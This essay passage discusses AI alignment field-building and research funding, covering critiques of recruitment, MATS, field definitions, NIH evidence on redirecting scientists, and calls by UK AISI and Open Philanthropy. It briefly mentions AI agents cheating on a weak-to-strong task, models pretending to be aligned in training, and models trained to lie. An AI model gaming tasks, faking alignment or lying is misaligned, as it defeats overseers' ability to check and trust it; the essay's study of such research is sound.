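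Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that a safety benchmark's correlation with general capability can depend on how the benchmark is scored. R-Judge asks models whether records of AI agents' behaviour are unsafe. Models' rankings on its official score had a correlation of 0.76 with their rankings on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When Wang and colleagues instead scored how often models recognised harmless records, the correlation was only 0.16. The official score also rewards calling records unsafe indiscriminately. A program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, which is higher than five of the 21 models scored.

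Wang and colleagues also used GPQA to measure general knowledge, though its creators intended it for experiments on supervising models that know more than people do.

### The case for restraint

Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares most alignment researchers to the drunk in an old joke who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. Wentworth illustrates this with two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each with a few months of funding. Alice works on getting a model to report what it knows, even when somebody has tampered with the sensors people use to check. She learns why this is hard, realises she is getting nowhere and moves to policy. Bob works on debate, gets small but visible results and carries on with his funders' support. If this happens across a field, most people end up working on tractable problems, whether or not those are the important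 ones.

Wentworth thinks individuals also avoid hard problems without noticing. A third newcomer, Carol, sees that tampered sensors could hide a disaster completely. She can't think where to begin and within seconds returns to something easier. She then justifies the switch, for example by hoping that future AI systems will solve the hard part.

Wentworth mainly blames recruitment through effective altruist student clubs, which he thinks brings in ordinary science undergraduates who aren't skilled enough to make progress. He would rather recruit people with roughly the ability of a physics postdoc and have them form a mostly separate community.

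The story of Alice and Bob is a plausible account of how funding shapes a field. But Wentworth acknowledges that the same selection would happen if the easy problems were the right ones, so the story can't show that researchers are working on the wrong things. He mostly assumes that they are and refers readers to other essays. One later reviewer replied that much of what he criticises is sensible, because people should work where they can make progress. Another commenter explained the decline of theory differently, saying that many people concluded all such work was doomed when MIRI, which had pioneered the approach, more or less declared defeat.

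Wentworth's description of recruits doesn't fit MATS well. Kidd calls it "quite wrong" from MATS's perspective in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*. In 2023 only 10 per cent of MATS fellows were undergraduates, and the typical fellow was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. Wentworth could still object, because he doubts that a doctorate in machine learning gives people the general technical skill he wants.

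A simpler argument for restraint is that newcomers take up the time of the few people who could solve the hardest problems. Suppose there are 20 such people, and each takes on three newcomers a year and spends one day a week supervising them. Each year, the field loses four researcher-years of its best people's work to train 60 newcomers. If a successful trainee then does ten years of equally good work, the field recovers that time when one trainee in 150 succeeds. If very powerful AI would leave a trainee only two useful years, one in 30 has to succeed. The argument is therefore strongest for people who think that AI will advance very quickly and that hardly anyone can learn to do this work.

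### The replies

MATS answered several of these worries in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023). MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth and through AI safety websites and discussion groups. It paid much less than an internship in industry and expected applicants to know the material in an introductory safety course. One month into the main part of the programme, each fellow had to submit a research plan describing a specific way AI could cause harm, how the project would help prevent it, and what the fellow would produce by when.

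MATS also argued that adding one safety researcher made up for adding 5 to 10 capabilities researchers, partly because most capabilities research has little to do with the most dangerous systems. At that rate, five fellows from each cohort going into capabilities research would cancel out the work of one safety researcher at most. But a fellow who joins a frontier company to improve its best model isn't a typical capabilities researcher. If one such person undid the work of ten safety researchers, five would undo the work of fifty, which was most of a MATS cohort at the time. Nobody has measured this ratio, and the case for recruiting widely depends heavily on it.

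Some of MATS's safeguards also kept recruitment narrow. People who hear about a programme from friends in AI safety are likely to share its aims, but they also come from the same social circles as people already in the field. MATS had already begun to advertise more widely in 2023, including on a popular YouTube channel.

People disagree about whether MATS has kept its aim clear as it has grown. One of Kidd's readers claimed that half of recent fellows couldn't say why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd replied that this was wrong and that fellows' coding scores and mentors' ratings had risen steadily. But those measures mostly reflect technical skill, and the complaint was about motive. Kidd added that more mentors now want people who can run experiments well, and welcomed the change.

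Someone who attended both the fourth and the eighth MATS programmes thought most fellows in the later one were very concerned about existential risk, though a few seemed never to have thought about it. Another reader suggested that the change came about because the first programmes drew on people who had cared about AI safety for years, and most of those people have now attended. Later fellows would then be newer to the subject even if MATS selected them in the same way.

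A more general reply is that nobody knows which approach will work, so the field should try many. Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, wanted a portfolio of approaches that wouldn't all fail for the same reason. If each approach independently has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 23 per cent with five approaches and 64 per cent with 20. But a hundred newcomers who join the first five approaches add much less than a few who start new ones. Recruiting widely therefore helps most if funders will pay for unfamiliar ideas. If funders mostly reward quick, visible results, as Wentworth expects, a larger field may just produce more work like Bob's.

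The founders may also have been wrong about what matters. Part of MIRI's early plan was for a small team, perhaps with only one philosopher, to build a safe AI itself. Much of the early mathematics concerned idealised agents, but the most capable systems turned out to be large neural networks trained on huge amounts of data. A field that had admitted only people who agreed with its founders would probably have adapted more slowly. But the founders saw the danger when almost nobody else did, so newcomers should have good reasons before rejecting their account of it.

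### Why people disagree about the mission

Drift is a change away from an agreed aim, but the field's critics don't agree on the aim. Wentworth and *Safetywashing* both hold that many researchers are working on the wrong things. Wentworth wants more people to work on the deep theoretical problems, while *Safetywashing* argues that alignment theory has been a counterproductive guide to research and that measurement should replace it.

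In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety broadly as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI. They argue that many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice treat the field as mainly about catastrophes from future systems. They want researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophes to work together more closely and to take part in political discussions of AI safety.

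The boundary influences what researchers read, whom they work with, and whom governments consult as experts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that with a broad definition, people would compare projects on their merits instead of ruling some out because of an arbitrary division between types of harm. Yu and colleagues used a similar definition in their review, so they counted tests for bias and toxic language as safety benchmarks.

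Whether the field has drifted depends largely on how it is defined. Researchers who move from superintelligence to discrimination in hiring software are still working on AI safety as Harding and Kirk-Giannini define it. They have left the field under Nguyen and Barnett's definition of alignment research, which covers only direct attempts to align superintelligent systems. Ren and colleagues count only research goals that can be measured separately from general capability. That would exclude a lot of work on making chatbots give answers people prefer, even if the people doing it want to prevent harm.

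A broad definition suits AI safety as a whole, because biased systems harm people whether or not anyone fears extinction. But it is a poor guide for a donor who wants to fund alignment. Such a donor can accept that research on bias is AI safety and still decline to fund it, as long as the call for proposals makes clear that it is excluded.

### Selecting by motive, by results or by problem

A field can keep its aim clear by selecting people by their motives. A former MATS fellow suggested that the program's website warn that AI could kill everyone, which might deter people who mainly want a line on their CV. The fellow also proposed a test, taken without internet access, on questions such as why training might produce a system that seeks power.

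Screening applicants for concern about existential risk would exclude capable people who dislike talk of extinction, and others who would do excellent work out of curiosity. The mentor who found the posters shallow cares less about this concern than about whether applicants want to understand deeply how intelligence works. Applicants can also learn which answers selectors want. Even perfect screening wouldn't stop researchers from drifting to easier problems, as Wentworth's Carol does although she cares about the hard one.

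Kidd thought that a project's contributors need to share its aims less closely than its leaders do. Leaders choose the problems and have to notice when a project has stopped being useful. An engineer who builds a good experiment helps regardless of why they took the job.

A second option is to judge the work and ignore why the person did it. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with capability. Funders could similarly ask whether a new training method improves safety by more than an ordinary increase in model size would. Judging the work this way lets in anyone who can do it and makes it harder to present ordinary AI development as safety research.

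But it favours work that produces results quickly. The same mentor once spent a three-month internship mostly thinking about AI safety, wrote only a few blog posts, and believes the internship led to deeper thinking later. A funder judging by output would probably have considered it a failure. The capability test also can't distinguish alignment from the rest of safety, because several benchmarks for bias and jailbreaks pass it. And any score can be gamed. For example, a program that calls everything unsafe would game R-Judge's.

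The third option is to state the problem so precisely that people can work on it without sharing the worry behind it. One example is the weak-to-strong problem, in which researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Someone who has never thought about extinction can try to raise the strong model's score, and others can check the result.

Defining research problems precisely excludes those that nobody yet knows how to define, which may include the most important ones. A precise definition can also omit part of the real problem. The researchers who gave the weak-to-strong problem to AI agents could patch the agents' ways of cheating, but they could not determine from any score whether the problem was a good model of people supervising superintelligent systems. If the founders misunderstood the danger, a precise definition could also keep hundreds of people working on the wrong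 problem.

Precise problems are best for recruiting widely, because they require the least of newcomers and keep their work on the subject. Judging by results works well for methods that others can test within a year or two, while early theory needs funders who are willing to wait and reviewers who understand it. Motive matters most for the few people who choose the problems and decide when to revise them, because a poor choice can misdirect everyone else for years before anyone notices.

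## How outsiders can be paid to work on a chosen problem

A funder with a precise question can let anyone apply, whatever they believe about AI risk, and judge each project by how well it answers the question. This brings in outsiders only if enough of them will leave their current topics for the money on offer. The best evidence on what it takes to get researchers to switch topics comes from medical research.

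### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

NIH, the main US funder of medical research, mostly pays for ideas that scientists propose themselves. It also issues requests for applications, which set aside money for a narrow topic such as treating opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. NIH staff often use these requests to fund topics where the agency has no active grants, much as an alignment funder might. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Kyle Myers (2020) used the requests to estimate how much money it takes to make scientists change direction.

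The requests that Myers studied typically offered $2 million to $3 million in total. An algorithm compared each request with a scientist's earlier papers and gave a higher score when both often used terms that are rare elsewhere. Myers then looked at who applied. If scientists apply to requests unlike their earlier work only when those requests offer far more money, Myers can use their choices to estimate how much money makes up for the difference.

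Competition makes it harder to measure how strongly scientists respond to money, because a large sum attracts rivals and lowers everyone's chance of winning. Scientists who care about the money may still not apply if they expect many rivals. Myers therefore first predicted each scientist's chance of applying from the sum and the closeness of the topic. Myers then added up the predictions for everyone else to get the number of rivals each scientist could expect, and included that number in a second estimate. In the lecture slides *The Economics of Science*, Myers (2023) warns that ignoring competition makes scientists look much less responsive to money than they are.

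Myers estimates that moving a scientist's topic by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in expected funding. An early abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the increase as $1 million a year, which implies that expected funding starts at about $330,000. This buys a small change of topic. Myers's examples suggest that, for a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, it is roughly the difference between turning next to a dengue vaccine in the same animals and turning to a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

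Larger changes in research direction cost more. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019), a London School of Economics blog post, estimates that a scientist would expect about $4 million to change their work by 30 per cent, more than NIH pays under any of its common grants. How close a scientist's work already is to the request matters far more than money in deciding who applies. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the closest 1 per cent of scientists has about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

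An alignment funder wouldn't have to pay these prices to everyone it recruits. They are for a typical scientist, whereas an open call attracts the people whose work is already closest to the topic. Medical researchers also own specialised equipment, and a single item often costs over $100,000. A mathematician or machine learning researcher can change topic and keep the same computer, though they still have to learn a new subject.

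Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a funder can make a call more attractive by accepting a larger share of applicants as well as by offering larger grants. It can also ask questions that outsiders already know how to approach, so that they don't have to move as far from their current work.

### What happens after scientists move

Myers tested whether the grants changed what people worked on by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the requested topic. Myers reported in the 2019 post that these changes fade after four to five years, but in the 2023 slides that they persist. A funder that wants a permanent shift should probably plan for a second grant.

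Targeted grants may still be worth the extra cost, since Myers found that they attracted more productive scientists.

People who change fields do weaker work on average, at least at first. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a study in which papers did worse the further their authors had moved from their earlier work. Papers by scientists who turned to COVID-19 during the pandemic also did worse. The effect appeared among both younger and older scientists, which suggests that losing an established reputation isn't the main cause. The researchers blamed the difficulty of finding their way around a new discipline, and noticed that newcomers' papers cited an unusual mix of earlier work. If they are right, newcomers to alignment need both money and advice from someone who knows the field.

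### The Alignment Project

UK AISI designed the Alignment Project to attract people from other disciplines. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the institute welcomes researchers "who may have never considered this topic before". It arranged its questions by discipline so that an economist or a mathematician could go straight to a familiar one, and it deliberately chose areas that it thought people in AI safety underrated.

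Applicants first wrote up to 1,200 words on their problem, timetable and budget. Assessors judged whether the proposal was relevant, feasible, new and likely to produce something usable, and whether the team could carry it out. The criteria did not cover applicants' views on extinction.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. With £27 million available, that is about £450,000 per funded project. An applicant had at most a 7.5 per cent chance of winning, so applying was worth about £34,000 on average. That is a reasonable reward for writing 1,200 words, but a modest one for redesigning a research programme. After shortlisting, the chance rose to 59 per cent, which made a full proposal much more worthwhile.

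Each shortlisted applicant was due to spend four weeks improving their proposal with a Research Sponsor assigned by the institute. If a sponsor gave each applicant one day a week, the 101 applicants would have taken up 404 days, or nearly two years of one expert's working time. That is a lot for a field short of experienced people. But the study of scientists who change fields suggests that newcomers need this kind of help, and it takes far less time than supervising 101 fellows.

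The winners include Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. They and their colleagues are applying methods from that work to AI systems and will examine whether developers can influence a system by controlling what it remembers. Another winner, LawZero, was already working on safe AI, so not every grant brought in an outsider.

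The third project in the announcement shows how hard it can be to separate alignment from capabilities research. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, are developing an optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model during training. Their method should make it easier to predict what training will produce, and they will test whether this helps people steer models away from bad behaviour. They will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. Those improvements would be useful to any AI company even if the steering failed, so a reviewer deciding whether to renew the grant should give most weight to the steering results.

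AISI has not reported how many of the 60 winners were new to alignment, and it is too early to know what they will work on when their grants end. The three projects it described don't indicate the share of newcomers, because it chose them to show the range of topics. AISI could measure the grants' effect by comparing the winners' papers from before and after the grant with those of the 41 applicants it shortlisted but did not fund. The comparison would be rough, because the winners had better proposals, but it would show whether people stayed with alignment or returned to their old subjects.

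In February 2026 UK AISI said that applications for another round would open that summer. By August it was saying that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

The length of a grant may matter as much as its size. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked academics how imaginary grants with randomly varied terms would affect their research. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but had no such effect on academics without a permanent job. Both longer and larger grants made people less concerned with speed. The grants were imaginary, but the answers suggest giving an established professor five years to attempt a hard question. A postdoc with the same grant would still worry about finding a job afterwards.

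The Alignment Project normally pays monthly in arrears, after recipients report on agreed milestones. This helps AISI notice when a team has returned to its old topic. Paying this way suits experiments better than early theory, where a researcher may spend a year finding out that the first idea was wrong.

### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research over five months. It invited both experts and people who had "barely thought about" the topics. Applicants first submitted a 300-word outline and could expect a reply within two weeks. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, and could pay for computing, a single project or a new organisation, or help a new professor start a laboratory. Funding new professors is a good way to recruit, because they are choosing what to work on anyway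 and have less existing work to abandon.

The call listed 21 research areas, including ways to detect harmful plans from a model's internal activity and tests of whether models pretend to be aligned during training. *TAIS RFP* (2025), a separate guide from Open Philanthropy, described each area in detail. Open Philanthropy also explained which dangers worried it and said it might ask applicants how their projects related to those dangers. Applicants could answer without thinking the dangers likely. They could also invent a connection to relabel old work, but a reviewer would at least have a specific argument to examine.

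Open Philanthropy admitted that its list favoured areas its assessors knew. It also set a high bar for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence and for conceptual work on the risks. Such proposals are among the hardest to assess, and they may have been the kind an outsider with an original idea was most likely to submit.

The call was partly an experiment to find out how many people wanted funding, and more did than the team could handle. Coefficient Giving's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025), a hiring notice, reports substantial interest throughout the year and a wish to reopen the call if the team of three could grow. It doesn't give the number of applicants, winners or newcomers. The number of winners can't be inferred from the $40 million budget, which could have paid for anything from 8 to 800 grants of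 the stated sizes. Open Philanthropy had said it had seen many researchers switch into safety and do impactful work, so it may have records of the missing figures.

### Prizes for answers

A funder who offers a prize pays for an answer, so they don't have to judge whether an applicant's plan is realistic. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, the tampered-sensor problem in Wentworth's story. Entrants proposed a training method, and the center's staff looked for a situation where it would fail. The center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, totalling $274,000.

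A counterexample refutes a proposal regardless of what its author thinks about extinction. But finding one requires a deep understanding of the problem, so the contest took up the time of people who could have been doing the research themselves. Such a contest requires less supervision, but some of the time saved goes to judging.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, also in 2022, offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. It was easier to judge because the organisers could run each task on models of different sizes and see whether performance fell. Eleven entries won the lowest prize of $5,000 each, and nobody won a higher one, so the organisers awarded $55,000 in total. Researchers at Google then tried the 11 tasks on larger models and found that performance kept falling on only four. An entry could therefore win and still be a poor guide to how future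 models would perform.

These totals don't show how many winners were new to alignment or how many kept working on it. Neither contest paid people while they worked, which favours those with free time, and $5,000 is too little to change careers on. A funder could get more from a prize by offering the best newcomers a six-month grant to continue. The prize would then be a work test open to anyone, including people whose CVs would never get them an interview.

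### Workshops and personal approaches

Some funders look for particular researchers instead of waiting for applications. They can hold a workshop where established academics hear about the problem from people they respect and discuss it without committing themselves. If a workshop for 40 professors costs $160,000 and two of them later start alignment projects, the funder has paid $80,000 for each of those two, before any grants. The workshop itself takes only a few days of experts' time, but each professor who starts a project will want advice for months. At least 300 researchers attended the December 2025 workshop in San Diego, but attendance doesn't measure how many people changed topic.

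When a workshop is a route to money, a professor who has met the funder can easily relabel next year's planned paper as safety research. The funder can reduce this risk by asking for a new research question at the workshop and having people who weren't there assess the proposals later.

Approaching someone individually requires less spending on travel but more preparation. The recruiter has to read the person's work and find an alignment problem related to it, as Hobbhahn learned to do with academics. At Coefficient, junior grantmakers may do some of this. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which advertises a fellowship with Coefficient's technical team, includes among the possible tasks conversations to "pitch" potential grantees on neglected work. A junior person can identify a suitable researcher, but a professor will probably want to discuss the technical details with someone more experienced.

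FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does and funds safety research, considered only researchers nominated by experts with a strong record for its grants. Its *Grantmaking* explains that it lacked the capacity to assess more. It had $12 million from Open Philanthropy. One grant went to Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley, for work on explaining the decisions of AI systems that play chess and Go better than people. Nominations save the funder a lot of reading and, if the nominators are careful, make relabelled work less likely. But they exclude anyone the nominators don't know, which is a serious fault in a scheme for recruiting outsiders.

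### Hiring famous mathematicians

People in the field have often proposed offering the world's best mathematicians very large sums to work on alignment. They argue that the hardest problems may need exceptional ability, and that even a slight chance of a breakthrough is worth a few million dollars. Coefficient's $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute shows that a funder will now back a leading mathematician quickly.

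Myers's findings suggest that salary is the least important part of such an offer. Researchers strongly prefer to stay near their own work, and a famous professor already has a secure job but lacks time. A funder should therefore offer to pay for relief from teaching and for several postdocs, over at least five years. The postdocs can learn the alignment literature in detail and spare the professor some of the search for what is already known.

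Such a group needs little routine supervision, but it needs help choosing a problem. A mathematician can spend years proving an elegant theorem about a system that doesn't resemble any real AI. This is also how relabelling would happen, since a topologist may sincerely believe that alignment needs topology. Before the group commits to a problem, an alignment researcher should ask which decision about a real model would change if the theorem were true.

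Hiring famous people might also make alignment more respectable, which would help because some academics still fear that colleagues will mock them for working on it. UK AISI publishes endorsements of the Alignment Project from well-known academics such as Shafi Goldwasser, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Endorsements are almost free and take no mentors' time. But if they do make alignment more respectable, researchers will be more tempted to relabel their other work as alignment in grant applications. An annual award for the best alignment result would be safer, because it would give status to finished work that others had examined.

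### One call written in three ways

The following comparison is a thought experiment with invented numbers, and no funder has tested it. A funder has $10 million and wants to fund research on detecting when AI models lie. It could word its call for proposals broadly, tie it to existential risk, or ask a precise technical question.

| Wording of the call | Who would probably apply | What a reviewer could check |
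|---|---|---|
| "Research that makes AI systems safer and more reliable" | Many machine learning researchers, including some who would add a new introduction to work already planned | Whether the research is sound, but hardly ever whether it is off the subject |
| "Research that reduces the risk of human extinction from AI" | Mostly people already in the field, and students who have taken its courses | Whether the argument linking the project to extinction is plausible |
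| "A method that detects when a language model is lying, which we will test on models you have not seen" | Specialists in interpretability, statistics and computer security, whatever they think about extinction | How many lies the method catches, and how often it raises a false alarm |

Suppose the broad call attracts 1,000 applications, of which 100 are relevant, including 60 from newcomers. The existential risk call attracts 250, of which 150 are relevant, including 20 from newcomers. The precise call attracts 200, of which 120 are relevant, including 60 from newcomers. If the first reading of each application takes an hour, the funder spends about 17 hours for each relevant application from a newcomer with the broad call, 12.5 with the existential risk call and 3.3 with the precise call.

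The result depends on the guess that a precise question doesn't deter outsiders. If only 15 relevant newcomers answered the precise call, finding each one would take about 13 hours of reading, and the call would lose its advantage over the existential risk wording. The Alignment Project's 800 applications slightly support the guess, since it asked fairly specific questions. But it asked many of them, across several disciplines, and a call with a single question would attract fewer people.

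Real calls mix these wordings. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 call, for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", was close to the broad version. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call combined specific topics with a frank explanation of the dangers behind them. This seems better than the precise wording alone, because people already worried about extinction can see why the question matters, and others can skip to the technical part. Open Philanthropy gave $1,186,000 towards the 2015 call and published a review of the call's effects about 18 months after the projects began. Few funders do this. A second review five years later would have shown who had stayed in the field.

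Careful reviewing can't fix one weakness of the precise call. To test a lie detector, the funder has to train models to lie, and every winning method could catch those lies but miss the ones a model has learned by itself. The funder could set aside perhaps $1 million of the $10 million for applicants who argue that the question is badly chosen and propose a better one. Those proposals would take longer to judge, but the best of them might come from an outsider who has studied deception in people or fraud in markets.
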